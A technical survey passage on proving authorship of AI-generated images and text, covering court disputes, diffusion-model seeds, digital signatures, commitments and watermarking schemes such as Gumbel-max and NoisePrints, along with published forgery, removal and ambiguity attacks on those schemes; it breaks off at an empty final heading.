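# Public-key proof of authorship for AI-generated content

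## What it means to prove who generated an output

Public-key proof of authorship is a family of cryptographic methods for showing who generated an image or text with an AI model. The person who generated it can later show that they did so, and with which model, prompt and settings, to people who share no secret with them. The methods include signed records of an output, commitments to a prompt, random seeds computed from the author's identity, and watermarks that carry a digital signature. They use public-key cryptography, in which one party keeps a private key and everyone else uses a matching public key. These methods are needed because a generated image is an array of pixel values, a copy has the same values, and nothing in either array records who ran the model.

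In a simple dispute, Alice writes a prompt, runs a public image model on her own computer, keeps the one picture she likes out of forty and publishes it. A week later Bob posts the same picture and says it is his. Both have the file, and Bob can also download the model and make a fair guess at the prompt. For these methods, Alice is the author because she ran the generation. Whether the law counts her as an author is a separate question, which depends on things like how much creative effort she put in.

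The Beijing Internet Court decided a similar dispute in *Li v. Liu* (2023). The plaintiff, Li, made a portrait with Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable image model, and posted it on 26 February 2023. Four days later the defendant, Liu, used the picture to illustrate a poem, without Li's signature watermark. Li submitted a video that recreated the picture using the model file, an add-on model at weight 0.75, the prompt, a long list of things to avoid, 33 denoising steps, a guidance value of 9 and the seed 2692150199. When Li changed individual prompts or parameters under the court's inspection, the model produced different pictures. The court accepted that Li had created the picture independently, "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", according to the court's summary in National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

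That condition matters because the video showed that Li held a complete recipe for the picture, and anyone Li had given it to could have made the same video. Liu claimed only to have found the picture through an internet search, so the court never had to choose between two people who could both regenerate it.

Another claimant, a content creator named Zhou, lost a copyright case in the same court over an AI-generated picture of a cat pendant. Zhou could not produce records of the original generation and tried to recreate the picture with the same software during the lawsuit. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* reports that the court rejected this "after-the-fact simulation" because Zhou had only had the software describe the finished picture and had not reproduced the original prompts. Zhou also lost on appeal,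 and Judge Wang Yanjie advised creators to keep detailed generation records. Such records help, but anyone can write an ordinary log file after the event, whereas cryptography can make some kinds of record infeasible to fabricate.

### From a seed to a picture or a sentence

What Alice can prove depends on what she controls. On her own computer, she controls every input to the picture, including the randomness.

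Her model is a latent diffusion model, which consists of a text encoder, a denoising network and a variational autoencoder (*Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation*, 2026). The autoencoder translates between images and latents, much smaller arrays that hold an image's content in compressed form. Stable Diffusion works on latents because denoising a small array takes far less computation than denoising a full image (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026).

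Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*, write the whole process as one function. The text encoder turns Alice's prompt into an embedding $e$, an array of numbers that represents its meaning. A sampling routine $G$ turns the seed $u$, a single number, into the starting noise $s = G(u)$. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 the starting noise has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 entries, drawn from the standard bell curve. The denoising network removes a little noise at a time, under the influence of $e$, until a clean latent remains, and the autoencoder's decoder expands that latent into pixels. With $m$ for the remaining settings, such as the number of steps, the picture is

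$$I = L_m(e, G(u)).$$

For this to be a function in the strict sense, the denoising must leave nothing to chance. Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026), in *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*, spell out a sampler with that property. Call the starting noise $z_T$. At step $t$ the network predicts the noise in $z_t$ twice, with the prompt $p$ and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

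$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \omega\,[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)].$$

The guidance scale $\omega$ sets how strongly the prompt influences the output. Each step computes the next latent as $z_{t-1} = k_1(t)\,z_t + k_2(t)\,\tilde\epsilon$, with coefficients fixed in advance, and after fifty steps (in the experiments) the sampler produces the final latent $z_0$. The seed only determines $z_T$. Some other samplers add fresh noise at every step, but software can also draw that noise from a seeded generator. Alice can therefore run the model again next year with the same inputs and get the same picture, whereas a new seed would give her a different picture of the same subject.

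A prompt without its seed is therefore weak evidence. PYMNTS describes a Chinese case in which even identical prompts failed to reproduce the original images. Other people can also obtain a prompt. Barry Sookman's *Copyright in AI Prompts* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which the defendant allegedly copied prompts that the image service Midjourney had displayed publicly beside the pictures, and used them to generate similar ones.

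Bob may also be able to recover the starting noise through inversion, which runs the denoising backwards from the finished latent. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 700 prompts with ten starting noises each, gave the algorithm the correct prompt and guidance scale, and measured how faithfully the recovered noise rebuilt the image. Fidelity averaged 40.61 decibels on a standard scale where higher is better, but it ranged from 6.08, a failure, to 69.61, which is nearly exact. For the prompt "a plant against a wall", one starting noise gave 8.62 and another 64.50. Bob's task is harder than theirs because he has only the pixels and must first encode them back into a latent, which adds error. Still, Alice cannot count on her starting noise staying hidden. Li's seed would fit into 32 bits, which allows only about 4.3 billion possible seeds, so someone with a good approximation of the noise could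 compare it with the noise generated from each one.

A language model's randomness can also come from a seed, although the model needs no starting noise. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next, and a sampler draws one. Suppose the candidates after "the sea was" are "grey" with probability 0.5, "calm" with 0.3 and "loud" with 0.2. The sampler takes a number between 0 and 1 from a seeded generator and picks "grey" if it is below 0.5, "calm" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "loud" if it is higher. The sampler appends the token, and the process repeats with the longer text. The seed, prompt and settings together determine the whole output.

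Authorship of text is harder to prove in some cases. If one token has nearly all the probability, as in the answer to a simple factual question, random sampling rarely changes the output and nearly all users get the same words. A hosted service may also choose the seed itself and never disclose it. Small rounding differences between machines can change one token and, as a result, the rest of the text. Lee and colleagues, writing about images, advise authors to archive the exact model and generation pipeline, because without them nobody can regenerate the output to check a claim.

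### The cryptographic tools

Cryptographic guarantees apply to attackers with limited computing power. Under most of them, an attack succeeds with at most *negligible probability*. The security parameter $\lambda$ is the target level of security, meaning that an attack should need more than $2^\lambda$ steps. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual definition: $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ is negligible if, for every polynomial, it is smaller than $1/\mathrm{poly}(\lambda)$ once $\lambda$ is large enough. For example, $2^{-\lambda}$ is negligible but $1/\lambda^{10}$ is not. If each of Bob's attempts to forge something of Alice's succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, then $2^{60}$ attempts, about a billion billion, give him at most a $2^{-68}$ chance of success.

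A *hash function* $H$ maps data of any length to a short value of fixed length. The US standards agency, in NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), asks two things of it. Nobody should be able to find an input for a given new output, and nobody should be able to find two different inputs with the same output. The latter property is collision resistance, which Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, a set of course notes, writes as

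$$\Pr[(x,y) \leftarrow \mathcal{A} : H(x) = H(y),\ x \neq y] = \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

for every efficient attacker $\mathcal{A}$. Alice can use the hash of her image file as a compact name for exactly that file. If Bob changes one pixel, the hash changes.

A *digital signature* scheme consists of three algorithms. $\mathsf{Generate}(1^\lambda)$ produces a private key $sk$ and a public key $pk$. $\mathsf{Sign}(sk, x)$ produces a signature $\sigma$ on a message $x$. $\mathsf{Verify}(pk, x, \sigma)$ answers true or false, and it answers true for honest signatures. Security means that an attacker loses the following game. The attacker receives $pk$ and may ask for signatures on any messages $x_1, \dots, x_Q$ of their choice. They then output a message $x^*$ and a signature $\sigma^*$, and win if the signature verifies and the message is new:

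$$\Pr[\mathsf{Verify}(pk, x^*, \sigma^*) = \mathsf{true}\ \wedge\ x^* \notin \{x_1, \dots, x_Q\}] \leq \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

Alice can sign the hash of her picture together with the sentence "I generated this". Bob cannot produce such a signature under her key, but he can sign the same picture under his own key, and his signature will verify just as well as hers. The security game does not rule this out, nor does it cover replay, the reuse of an old signature. The lecture notes *Digital Signatures* leave replay to counters or time stamps added on top of the scheme.

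A *commitment* fixes data now and lets its owner reveal it later. In the simplest version, Alice picks a random string $r$ and publishes $c = H(r \,\|\, x)$, where $x$ is her prompt and seed and $\|$ joins the two strings. Later she reveals $r$ and $x$, and anyone can recompute $c$. She cannot reveal a different $x$ without finding a collision in $H$, and the random string prevents Bob from testing guesses at the prompt against $c$ before she reveals it.

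A *pseudorandom function* $F_k$ has a key $k$. To anyone without the key, its outputs look like those of a function that assigns an independent random value to every input. Wu states this as a guessing game. A referee flips a coin $b$ and connects the attacker either to $F_k$ or to a truly random function, the attacker outputs a guess $b'$, and the function is secure if

$$\big|\Pr[b'=1 \mid b=0] - \Pr[b'=1 \mid b=1]\big| = \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

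Alice can compute the seed of her seventeenth picture as $F_k(17)$ and recompute it at any time, and no one else can predict it. If she publishes $k$, the definition no longer guarantees anything, so a public-key scheme needs a different assumption about its function.

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. NIST illustrates this with the protocol behind Schnorr signatures. The public values are $g$ and $y = g^x$ in a group where computing $x$ from $y$ is infeasible, and the prover wants to show that she knows $x$. She picks a random $r$ and sends $g^r$. The verifier replies with a random number $c$. She returns $s = r - cx$, and the verifier checks that $g^s y^c = g^r$.

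A prover who could answer two different challenges $c$ and $c'$ for the same $g^r$ could compute $x = (s - s')/(c' - c)$ from her answers $s$ and $s'$, so a prover who does not know $x$ will almost always fail. A verifier could also pick $s$ and $c$ first and then compute a matching $g^r$, which yields a record that looks exactly like a real conversation. The real conversation therefore reveals nothing about $x$ to a verifier who chooses challenges at random. Replacing the verifier's challenge with a hash of $g^r$ and a message turns the protocol into a signature scheme.

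In the dispute with Bob, Alice could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that she knows a seed that leads to her picture, without revealing the seed. The computation required is a serious obstacle. Lee and colleagues consider using such proofs to protect the secret behind a watermark, but they describe the verification as computationally demanding.

### Four things "this is mine" can mean

When Alice says a picture is hers, she may mean that she had it first, that she owns it, that it came from a particular model, or that she generated it with particular parameters. People mix up these claims, and so do some technical papers.

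The claim "I had this first" is about dates, and time-stamping a file can support it. But Lee and colleagues point out that anyone can time-stamp any object, including one they did not make. If Bob copies the picture from Alice's shared folder before she publishes it, he can get the earlier stamp.

*I own this* is a statement about rights. If Alice generated the picture for an employer or sold it to a magazine, she may be its author but have no claim to it. Lee and colleagues use "proof-of-ownership" for what time stamps and watermarks provide, as is common in their field, but a time stamp or a secret watermark provides no information about contracts.

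Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, distinguish attribution to a model, to the model's owner and to the person who wrote the prompt. A newspaper checking a suspicious photograph might want to know whether a particular model produced it. If a company puts the same mark on everything its model produces, the mark cannot settle a dispute between two customers over who generated an output.

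To claim authorship of a picture is to say, "I generated this with these parameters." Anyone with the model can test whether the parameters yield the picture, but regenerating it doesn't show whether Alice was the one who ran them. Li's video addressed only the first point. More than one person can also truthfully make the same claim. If Alice and Carol both type "red fox" into the same model with the same default settings and leave the seed at 42, they both generate the same picture. To tell them apart, something in the generation has to depend on who ran it.

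### False claims, framing and removal

Bob can also attack in different ways. In a *false claim*, he says that he made Alice's picture. In *framing*, he makes it appear that Alice produced something she did not, such as a hateful image. In *removal*, he alters her picture so that she can no longer prove her link to it. More than one of these can happen at once. According to National Law Review, the plaintiff in *Li v. Liu* complained that the missing signature watermark had led readers to take Liu for the author, and the court held that removing the watermark infringed Li's right of authorship.

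A defence against one of these may not stop the others. Suppose Alice attaches a signature to her file as metadata, as in C2PA, an industry standard for provenance records. Framing her becomes infeasible, because Bob would need her private key. Removal is still trivial because, as Fairoze and colleagues note, anyone can detach such a record from its content. Bob can then attach a record signed with his own key, which makes his false claim of authorship look as valid as hers.

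A scheme meant to stop Bob from claiming Alice's picture can still let him pass off his own as hers. Lee and colleagues compute the seed with a public function of the author's identifier and the generation parameters, and argue that Bob cannot then find parameters under his own name that yield Alice's picture. But Alice's identifier is public, so Bob can feed it into the function, generate a hateful image and present the parameters as hers. A procedure that accepted them without requiring Alice's signature would help him frame her.

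For watermarks that survive editing, the usual guarantee against false alarms, which Lin and colleagues call soundness, covers only attackers who act independently of the keys. It doesn't cover someone who has studied Alice's marked pictures or can submit images to the detector, and these are the people most likely to try to frame her.

Resistance to removal and resistance to framing also conflict. An ordinary signature fails when one bit changes, so saving the picture in a more compressed format breaks it. A checker that tolerates such edits must accept files that Alice never produced in exactly that form, all of which would be forgeries under the standard definition. Lin and colleagues therefore count a text as a forgery only if it is far, by some chosen measure, from everything the key holder generated. A good measure is hard to choose. If it counts changed words, deleting "not" from a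 long text of Alice's leaves the result very close to what she generated, though it may now say the opposite. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single measure can capture every decision about attribution, and propose that the checker also recover the original passage so that people can compare the two.

### What "without shared secrets" means

With a public-key proof of authorship, a stranger, a court or Bob himself can verify Alice's claim of authorship from public information, but cannot use that information to forge such a claim.

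A message authentication code, by contrast, is a tag that Alice computes from a message and a secret key. In Wu's definitions, the same key $k$ appears in $\mathsf{Sign}(k, x)$ and in $\mathsf{Verify}(k, x, t)$, where $t$ is the tag, so everyone who can check a tag can also make one. If Alice gives her key to a platform for checking, a valid tag proves to the platform that the message came from her. It doesn't prove this to a judge, since the platform could have computed the tag too. Watermarks that need the same secret key for placing and detecting have the same defect. Bellare and Rogaway note in their textbook that the security notion for signatures differs from the one for message authentication only in that the attacker has the public key. This difference allows a signature to serve, in NIST's account, as evidence to a third party that the claimed signer made it.

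Under this arrangement, Alice must still keep her private key secret, because Bob can sign as Alice if he steals it. Lee and colleagues go further and use no secret at all. The author's identifier, the prompt, the settings and the free random bits may all be public. Bob then has no key to steal, but he can run the generation under Alice's name because no step requires something only she can do.

Both arrangements depend on the public information being correct. A valid signature shows that the holder of some private key signed the picture, but not that the key belongs to Alice. NIST relies on certificates for that, in which a trusted authority signs a statement tying a key to its owner. Lee and colleagues likewise assume a trusted system for registering and validating identities. Without one, Bob could publish a key or an identifier under Alice's name and pass every check as her. A checker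 who wants to regenerate the picture also needs the model. If the model is no longer available, Lee and colleagues treat the claim as unverifiable rather than false.

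## Watermarks and seeds that depend on a secret

Most watermarks for AI output work like a message authentication code, using the same secret key to place the mark and to detect it. A company that runs a model can use such a mark to recognise its own output without storing copies, and Alice could mark her pictures with a key of her own. The mark is in the words or pixels themselves, so nobody can simply detach it like metadata, and it survives some editing. However, every check needs somebody who holds the key.

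### A keyed choice for every word

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a text watermark that leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces only the source of randomness. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, call it Gumbel-max. A pseudorandom function takes the secret key $k$, the last $h$ tokens and a candidate token $v$, and returns a score $r_t(v)$ between 0 and 1. To anyone without the key, the scores look like independent random numbers. If the model gives candidate $v$ the probability $p_t(v)$, the sampler picks

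$$x_t = \arg\max_v\, r_t(v)^{1/p_t(v)}.$$

In the "the sea was" example, "grey" has probability 0.5, "calm" 0.3 and "loud" 0.2. If the key yields the scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the sampler compares $0.6^{2} = 0.36$, $0.9^{3.33} = 0.70$ and $0.5^{5} = 0.03$, and writes "calm". Over many different keys it would still write "grey" half of the time, because $-\ln r$ behaves like a random waiting time, and dividing it by $p$ gives a waiting time with rate $p$. The candidate with the largest $r^{1/p}$ has the shortest waiting time, and a candidate with rate $p$ has the shortest time with probability $p$.

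The detector needs the key and the text, but neither the model nor the prompt. It recomputes the score of every token that actually appears and adds up

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\ln\big(1 - r_t(x_t)\big).$$

In a text written without the key, each score is uniform between 0 and 1, each term has mean 1, and the sum follows the Gamma$(n,1)$ distribution, with mean $n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$. In a marked text the sampler has favoured high scores, so the sum is larger, by an amount that depends on how much choice the model had. A chosen token of probability 0.5 contributes 1.5 on average and one of probability 0.2 contributes 2.28, but a token that was certain contributes 1, as in unmarked text. If the model had a choice like the one about the sea at each of 100 tokens, the sum would average about 178. An unmarked text of that length averages 100 and has less than a one in five hundred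 million chance of reaching 178. The answer to a simple factual question carries almost no mark, because the model has little choice of tokens.

### Keyed starting noise for images

In an image model, the randomness is in the starting noise, so a secret key can determine part of that noise. Gaussian Shading repeats a user's message many times, encrypts the result with the key and uses the encrypted bits to set the signs of the noise entries. Gesny and Giboulot (2026) point out in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* that a fixed key and message rule out half of the range of starting noise, and an unlucky user may be left with the half that gives worse pictures. The marked images are indistinguishable from unmarked ones only if each image uses a new random value. Shehata, Kolluri and Saxena (2024), in *CLUE-MARK*, consider that condition hard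 to meet in practice. If it isn't met, anyone who averages enough marked images can see the pattern.

Pseudorandom error-correcting codes avoid the repetition. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, set out the steps. An encoder takes the key and a message and produces a codeword $c$, a string with one bit for each noise entry. The encoder uses fresh randomness every time, and without the key nobody can tell its codewords from coin flips. The generator then draws ordinary starting noise, keeps the size of each entry and sets the sign:

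$$x_i' = (2c_i - 1)\,|x_i|.$$

A 1 in the codeword makes the corresponding noise entry positive, and a 0 makes it negative. Ordinary noise also has random signs, so the marked noise looks ordinary. To check a picture, the key holder inverts it, usually with an empty prompt because the real one is unknown, and reads off the signs. Inversion introduces some errors, but if their number stays below a limit set by the code, the decoder corrects them and returns the message.

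*Hidden in the Noise* (Arabi, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) describes WIND, a system that uses no message. WIND picks a number $i$, hashes it together with a long secret string and uses the hash as the seed for the starting noise. To check a suspicious picture, the model's owner inverts it with the private model weights and compares the recovered noise with every starting noise the system could have used. The recovered noise nearly always had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the true starting noise (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When a forger inverted a marked picture with a similar public model and generated a new picture from the result, the similarity was 5.3 standard deviations below that threshold.

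### Whoever can detect can forge

Shehata and colleagues formally define a marking procedure that takes a prompt and a key $k$, and an extraction procedure that takes an image and the same $k$. With $k$, Bob can run Gumbel-max on his own computer with any language model, or draw starting noise with a valid codeword and generate any picture he likes. The resulting mark is genuine in every technical respect, since he has done exactly what the legitimate generator does.

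Like a message authentication code, a detector's result should therefore persuade only people who already trust everyone with the key. That is good enough for a company that wants to sort its own output from other people's, but it is weak evidence if the company accuses a customer of having made a hateful picture. Marks that carry a digital signature are meant to solve this problem.

Some forgeries do not require the key. Gesny and Giboulot consider an attacker who has one user's marked images and knows how the system works. The attacker can invert an image, read the user's encrypted codeword from the signs of the recovered noise, and put it into the starting noise of a new picture. The detector then attributes the new picture to that user, even though the attacker never learns what the codeword means. Because encryption hides a message but does not prevent copying, Gesny and Giboulot conclude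 that both Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom codes are highly insecure against this kind of impersonation.

A detector open to public queries can also leak the secret. According to Lee and Chang, Google already lets the public query the detector for its SynthID watermark, and Anthropic has announced a detection service for its text watermarks. Lee and Chang attacked an image watermark that hides its codeword behind a secret rotation of the noise. They recovered the rotation from a batch of queries fixed in advance, which would let an attacker remove marks with small, targeted changes. Their replacement uses a fresh rotation for every image. They prove that an attacker who fixes the queries in advance can then remove the mark no better than someone who adds random noise with a budget $\sqrt{2}$ times larger, up to a negligible advantage. The proof covers only removal, and the party with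 the key can still forge marks.

### Publishing half of a key

Milis and colleagues measured how much a public detector would help an attacker. They compared attackers who had no detector with attackers whose detector returned either a yes or no, a p-value (the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high), or the score of every token. In the forgery tests, they tried to make the 1,000 longest human-written answers from a question-and-answer dataset, about 220 tokens each, pass as the output of a watermarked model. The detector's false-alarm rate was one in a thousand.

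In the word-edit attack, a small language model suggests plausible substitutes for up to 10% of the words. An attacker without a detector can only take the likeliest substitute. An attacker who sees token scores replaces the lowest-scoring words with the highest-scoring substitutes. In the rephrasing attack, a language model rewrites the whole text, and the token scores can steer each choice. These are the success rates against Gumbel-max with a single key:

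| Attack | No detector | Yes or no | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery by word edits | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Removal by word edits | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |

Plain rephrasing removed the watermark from 70% of texts even without access to the detector, so access mainly helps with forgery. A detector that returns a p-value is nearly as dangerous as one that returns token scores, because an attacker can submit a text with and without a word and compute the word's score from the change. Which forgery method works depends on the watermark. On a scheme that boosts a secret "green list" of words, token scores raised the success rate of forgery by rephrasing to 78.6%, while forgery by word edits stayed at 1.3%.

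A yes-or-no detector looks safe by these numbers, but the provider has to run it, and anyone else who uses it has to trust the provider's answer. A detector that others can run themselves contains the key, so they can see every score.

The remedy that Milis and colleagues propose is to publish one key and keep another. For each token, a coin flip decides whether the sampler uses $k_{\text{pub}}$ or $k_{\text{priv}}$. Anyone can compute the sum $S_{\text{pub}}$ with the public key. The provider also computes $S_{\text{priv}}$, tests a combination of the two for the watermark, and then tests whether they are out of balance:

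$$T = S_{\text{pub}} - S_{\text{priv}}.$$

In an untouched text, marked or not, each token is equally likely to score higher under either key. The provider can therefore flip the signs of the per-token differences at random 50,000 times and count how often chance gives a $T$ as extreme as the observed one. A forger who works with the public key raises $S_{\text{pub}}$ but not $S_{\text{priv}}$, so this test tends to detect a successful forgery of the public half.

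It caught most forgeries by attackers who ignored the second test. Milis and colleagues then tried attackers who knew about the test and stopped editing once the public evidence was somewhat stronger than necessary. The best of these attacks using word edits fooled the public detector on 99.9% of texts and both private tests on 44.7%. The paper makes "no unforgeability claim" for the design. The design is hard to use as a proof of authorship because outsiders can check only the half of the evidence that Bob can fake almost at will, and they again have to trust a key holder to run the better test. It also identifies the company whose model wrote the text, not the customer who asked for it.

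### A second watermark that also verifies

Even if Alice holds the only key to her watermark and reveals it just once, in court, Bob can answer with a watermark of his own. Craver, Memon and colleagues (1998), in *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques*, showed that he can construct one that appears to be in the disputed picture already, without altering a pixel. People now call this the ambiguity attack or inversion attack.

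Suppose Alice keeps an original $I$ in her drawer, adds her mark $W_A$ and publishes $\tilde I = I + W_A$. To check a claim, a court subtracts the claimant's original from the published picture and looks for the claimant's mark in the difference. Bob invents a mark $W_B$, subtracts it from the published picture and presents the result as his original:

$$I_B = \tilde I - W_B.$$

The difference between the published picture and $I_B$ is exactly $W_B$, so Bob's mark verifies. The court then has to find out which original came first. Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith (2003), in *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks*, describe the usual method, which is to look for each party's mark in the other party's original. If Bob had simply added his mark to Alice's picture, her mark would be in his supposed original and his would be missing from hers. After the inversion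 attack, however, the court finds

$$I - I_B = W_B - W_A \qquad\text{and}\qquad I_B - I = W_A - W_B.$$

Alice's private original contains $W_B$ when measured against Bob's original, and Bob's contains $W_A$ when measured against hers. Because the evidence is the same on both sides, the court cannot decide. A watermark that nobody can erase does not resolve this. *Digital Image Watermarking*, by Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja, likewise concludes from attacks of this kind that a permanent mark does not by itself establish ownership.

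Craver and colleagues responded to their own attack with a *non-invertible* scheme, in which the owner must compute the mark from a hash of the original. Bob's task is then circular, because he needs $I_B$ to compute $W_B$ and $W_B$ to compute $I_B$. Other researchers found shortcuts, and Adelsbach and colleagues identified a general weakness in such designs. A watermark detector tolerates edits, so it sometimes reports a mark that nobody placed. Bob can therefore succeed without inverting the hash. He invents an original and a key, computes the mark they yield, and tests whether the detector finds it, repeating until it does. With a false-alarm rate of $2^{-10}$, he needs about a thousand attempts.

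Adelsbach and colleagues therefore require a trusted party's signature inside every valid mark, so that Bob cannot produce a candidate by himself. Their proof holds only if he has no access to the trusted party. Li and Chang (2004), in *On the Possibility of Non-invertible Watermarking Schemes*, thought a low false-alarm rate could replace that party. In their scheme, Alice uses a cryptographic pseudorandom generator to expand a secret key of $\sqrt{n}$ bits into a mark of $n$ plus and minus signs. With $n = 10{,}000$, there are at most $2^{100}$ valid marks among $2^{10{,}000}$ possible sign patterns. Bob cannot search through all the valid marks, and they are so sparse that a picture almost never contains one by accident.

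Li and Chang prove the scheme secure by showing that a successful Bob could be used to break the generator. In the proof, a sign pattern is put into a random picture, and Bob is asked to find a valid mark there. If the pattern came from real coin flips, the picture almost certainly contains no valid mark for him to find. If the pattern came from the generator, he sometimes succeeds. His success rate would therefore distinguish the generator's output from true randomness, which is infeasible if the generator is secure.

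The proof works for sufficiently large $n$, and a later analysis, *Achieving non-ambiguity of quantization based watermarking* (2006), put the required length above $3.07 \times 10^9$ values, about a thousand times the three million in a color picture of a thousand by a thousand pixels. A follow-up, *Non-ambiguity of blind watermarking*, gave a far more practical condition. For a key of $m$ bits and a detection threshold $a$ per value, $n \geq 1.39\,m/a^2$ is enough to make both ambiguity attacks and missed detections negligibly rare.

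### NoisePrints: the starting noise as the mark

A diffusion model already uses thousands of random values to generate each of Alice's pictures. *NoisePrints* (Goren, Katzir and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses these values as the watermark and changes only how the seed enters the generation. The method falls between secret-key watermarks and a public proof. Detectors don't need to hold a standing key. Instead, Alice keeps a secret seed for each picture and, if a dispute arises, reveals it or proves that she knows it.

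She picks a secret seed $s$, computes its hash $h(s)$ and uses the hash to start the random generator, which produces the starting noise $\varepsilon(h(s))$. The hash means that Bob cannot choose noise that suits a picture and then work back to a seed for it. To verify a claim $(x, s)$, the checker encodes the picture $x$ into a latent $E(x)$ with the public autoencoder, recomputes the noise and takes the cosine similarity:

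$$\phi(x,s) = \frac{\langle E(x),\, \varepsilon(h(s))\rangle}{\|E(x)\|\;\|\varepsilon(h(s))\|}.$$

The claim passes if $\phi$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. The checker never runs the diffusion model, so the model's owner can keep it private, provided the autoencoder is public. Encoding a Stable Diffusion 2.0 picture takes about 0.04 seconds on a consumer graphics card and the comparison takes under a millisecond, whereas inversion takes over three seconds.

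This works surprisingly well given that the model is meant to remove the noise. Goren and colleagues offer an explanation from optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another with as little movement as possible. Diffusion models seem to map each noise array to a nearby latent. For latents $x$ and noise $y$ of fixed length, $\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\langle x, y\rangle$, so a short distance means a large inner product. The evidence for the method is empirical, and Goren and colleagues don't claim a general guarantee.

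The false-positive calculation is geometry. Noise from an unrelated seed points in a uniformly random direction in $d$ dimensions, and in high dimensions nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one. The probability that a random seed passes is

$$\Pr[\phi \geq \tau] = \tfrac12\, I_{1-\tau^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2}, \tfrac12\right) \leq \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{d-1}{2}\,\tau^2\right),$$

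where $I$ is a standard function, the regularised incomplete beta function. Goren and colleagues choose $\tau$ so that this probability is $2^{-128}$. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, with $d = 16{,}384$, a random cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.0078$, and the threshold of 0.102 lies 13 standard deviations out. Genuine pictures averaged 0.482. Solving the exponential bound for $d$ gives about $1.39 \times 128/\tau^2$, the condition from the older watermarking work with 128 in place of the key length.

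| Model | Latent entries | Mean score | Threshold | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 16,384 | 0.482 | 0.102 | 100% |
| SDXL | 65,536 | 0.431 | 0.051 | 99% |
| Flux.1-schnell | 262,144 | 0.197 | 0.0255 | 99% |
| Flux.1-dev | 262,144 | 0.202 | 0.0255 | 99% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | 1,297,920 | 0.068 | 0.0115 | 100% |

The prompt that consistently failed asked for a minimalistic logo of a logistics company. The resulting pictures had large uniform areas, where little of the starting noise survives. Alice can run the check right after generating a picture to see if it is too plain to protect.

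Her seed also has to be long, because hashing does not stop Bob from trying every 32-bit seed. At the 0.18 milliseconds per comparison that Goren and colleagues measured, trying them all would take about nine days on one graphics card, plus the time to generate the noise.

### Edited pictures and rival claims

Goren and colleagues tested how robust the score is to editing on Stable Diffusion 2.0. They varied brightness and contrast, blurred the pictures, added noise, resized them and compressed them as JPEGs down to quality 10. As long as the pictures remained reasonably close to the originals, NoisePrints still recognised more than 90% of them at the $2^{-128}$ threshold. WIND was more robust to very heavy blur or noise. NoisePrints did better than WIND, Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom codes when an attacker partly re-noised a picture and used another diffusion model to remove the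 noise.

The most damaging attack targeted the correlation itself. The attacker estimates the starting noise by inversion, then adjusts the latent in 100 small steps to move it away from that estimate while keeping it close to the original picture. This weakened the mark much more than ordinary edits did and reduced image quality moderately, though NoisePrints again held up better than the other three methods. Goren and colleagues accept that no watermark can withstand every attack that preserves quality.

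Rotating or cropping a picture misaligns it with its noise. Bob can also plant a mark in Alice's picture by picking any seed, computing its noise and blending some of it into the picture's latent. To reach a cosine of 0.1, he only has to add a component about a tenth as long as the latent. The altered copy then passes verification with his seed. The $2^{-128}$ figure doesn't rule this out because it applies to a fixed picture and a random seed.

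For these cases Goren and colleagues add a dispute protocol. Each claimant $i$ submits a picture $x_i$, a seed $s_i$ and, if needed, a transformation $g_i$, such as a rotation, that lines the rival's picture up again. The checker accepts a claim only if the seed matches both the claimant's own picture and the rival's:

$$\phi(x_i, s_i) \geq \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi(g_i \cdot x_j,\, s_i) \geq \tau.$$

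If exactly one claimant passes both checks, that claimant wins. Alice's seed matches her own picture, and it also matches Bob's altered copy because he added his noise without removing hers. Bob's seed matches his copy but not the picture Alice submits, so he loses. This asymmetry defeats the ambiguity attack, because Bob would need a seed that already matches Alice's untouched picture, and finding one by trial takes about $2^{128}$ attempts. If he only rotated her picture, she supplies the rotation that undoes it. In tests with rotations of up to 45 degrees and crops down to 60%, all pictures passed after realignment.

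Bob can still force a draw by removing Alice's correlation from his copy and planting his own. Each seed then matches only its owner's version, and the protocol leaves the dispute unresolved. A photographer whose picture Bob has doctored in the same way has no seed and so cannot enter a competing claim. Goren and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable for telling real images from generated ones. A passing score links a picture only to its starting noise, not to the prompt, the settings or the model.

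### Proving knowledge of the seed without showing it

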